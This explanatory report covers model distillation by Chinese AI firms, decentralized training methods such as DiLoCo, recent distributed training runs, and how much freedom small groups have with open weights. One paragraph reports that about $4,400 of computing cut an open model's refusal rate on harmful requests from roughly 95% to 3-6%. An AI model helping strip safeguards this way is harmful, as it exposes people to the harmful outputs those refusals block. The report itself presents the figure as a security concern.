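Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion fragments, 25 times as many as were needed to train R1's student models. According to Bot Mutiny, a joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and the FBI on 8 September described industrial-scale campaigns by six leading Chinese developers, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. The House chairmen add that the developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from.

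Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

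Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better. A several-fold saving is large, but it cannot by itself make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and DeepSeek's efficient design did not come from Claude's answers. But there are signs that distillation has limits. When the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on writing attacks against software, it did better than any earlier open-weight model but fell well short of the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A distilled model is likely to be weakest in the areas where its developers put the fewest questions to the original model.

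If the American companies respond by hiding more of their models' reasoning or screening customers more strictly, they will hinder outside researchers, including university groups, as well as competitors.

### Training on computers that are far apart

Large training runs normally happen in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. Each GPU holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and calculates how every weight should change. The GPUs then average these changes and apply the result before any of them takes the next step. Home internet connections send about 60 million bits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way over such connections would take about 5,000 years.

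In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method, DiLoCo, that makes the exchanges rare.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for, say, 100 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every weight has moved since the start.
4. The sites exchange these movements and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the copy it started from, and the next round begins.

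Suppose one weight starts at 1.00. After 100 steps it stands at 1.30 at one site and 1.10 at the other. The movements are 0.30 and 0.10, the average is 0.20, and both sites restart from 1.20. (DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous rounds' movement, so that a steady trend builds up speed.)

For a model with 10 billion weights at 32 bits each, a site has to send 320 billion bits and receive as many, which takes about three hours at 60 million bits a second. A run of 10,000 steps at 30 seconds each would need about three and a half days of calculation.

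| Sites exchange | Bits per weight | One exchange | All exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 32 | 3 hours | 3.4 years |
| Every 100 steps | 32 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| Every 100 steps | 8 | 44 minutes | 3 days |
| Every 500 steps | 8 | 44 minutes | 15 hours |

Douillard and colleagues found that the model's performance fell only slightly with up to 500 training steps between exchanges. Later methods send only the largest weight changes, or continue training during the exchange.

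Adding sites makes training less efficient because their copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations. Going from one site to eight has the same effect on the model as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

In Pluralis Research's approach, each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, so a gaming card can help train a model too large to fit on it. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines even better, because most of the computation goes into having the model attempt problems. A machine doing this sends back only text, which is tiny compared with the weights.

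### The largest distributed runs

In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion word fragments. Its sites calculated for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results as 8-bit numbers. That exchange requires a connection about six times faster than the home connection in the example. Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights, and Nous Research trained Consilience, which has 40 billion. In December 2025 Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion weights on its Templar network.

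INTELLECT-1, Consilience and the Pluralis model each took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations to train, which Epoch AI puts at about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. INTELLECT-1 would score around 98 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Apertus took at least ten times as much compute as any of the three, so researchers with a large share of one public supercomputer have so far managed larger training runs than volunteers and start-ups working across the internet.

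The computation used in distributed training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, distributed runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long, and thinks the obstacle will be finding enough computers, not bandwidth. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, has equipment worth about $30 billion, a sum that would cover a frontier run. Epoch AI thinks distributed networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

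Large companies can also use distributed training, and Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research on it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that large companies could link several of their own data centres for one training run, so they would not need to find ten gigawatts of electricity in one place.

Public laboratories could copy that idea. JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI together have the capacity of about 39,000 H100s and could repeat Grok 4's training in about a year, or somewhat longer because training across separate sites is less efficient. They would have to turn away all their other users during that time.

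### What a group can decide for itself

Someone who downloads a model can change its behaviour for very little money. The House chairmen cite an assessment in which $4,400 of computing cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3 and 6%. That is alarming for security, but it also shows that a small laboratory can experiment on one of the strongest open models. The laboratory can also study the model's internals.

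A group that starts from released weights cannot revisit the choices made before release. For example, it can't use Kimi to study whether the order of the training text matters, because Moonshot settled that order before releasing the weights. Most developers also don't publish their training text. The Allen Institute publishes its training text and code, so researchers can use its Olmo models to study questions they can't study with others. But Olmo models are smaller and weaker than the leading Chinese ones.

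Distilling a model gives a group less freedom than downloading an open-weight one. The student model picks up its teacher's tendencies and some of its errors, and if the teacher is closed, its owner's terms limit what the group may do with the student.

Only distributed training from scratch lets a group make every choice itself, including the training text, its order and the design of the model. But the group must persuade others to lend their machines for its research question rather than their own, much as it would have to persuade a supercomputer's allocation committee. Even distributed projects often start from a company's model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had trained and released.

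Small groups therefore depend heavily on a few companies' willingness to keep publishing weights, which can change. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba has been leaning towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models.

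DEC had a reason to keep supplying laboratories because it relied on revenue from their orders. But a university group that downloads Kimi pays Moonshot nothing, so Moonshot would lose little revenue by denying it access.
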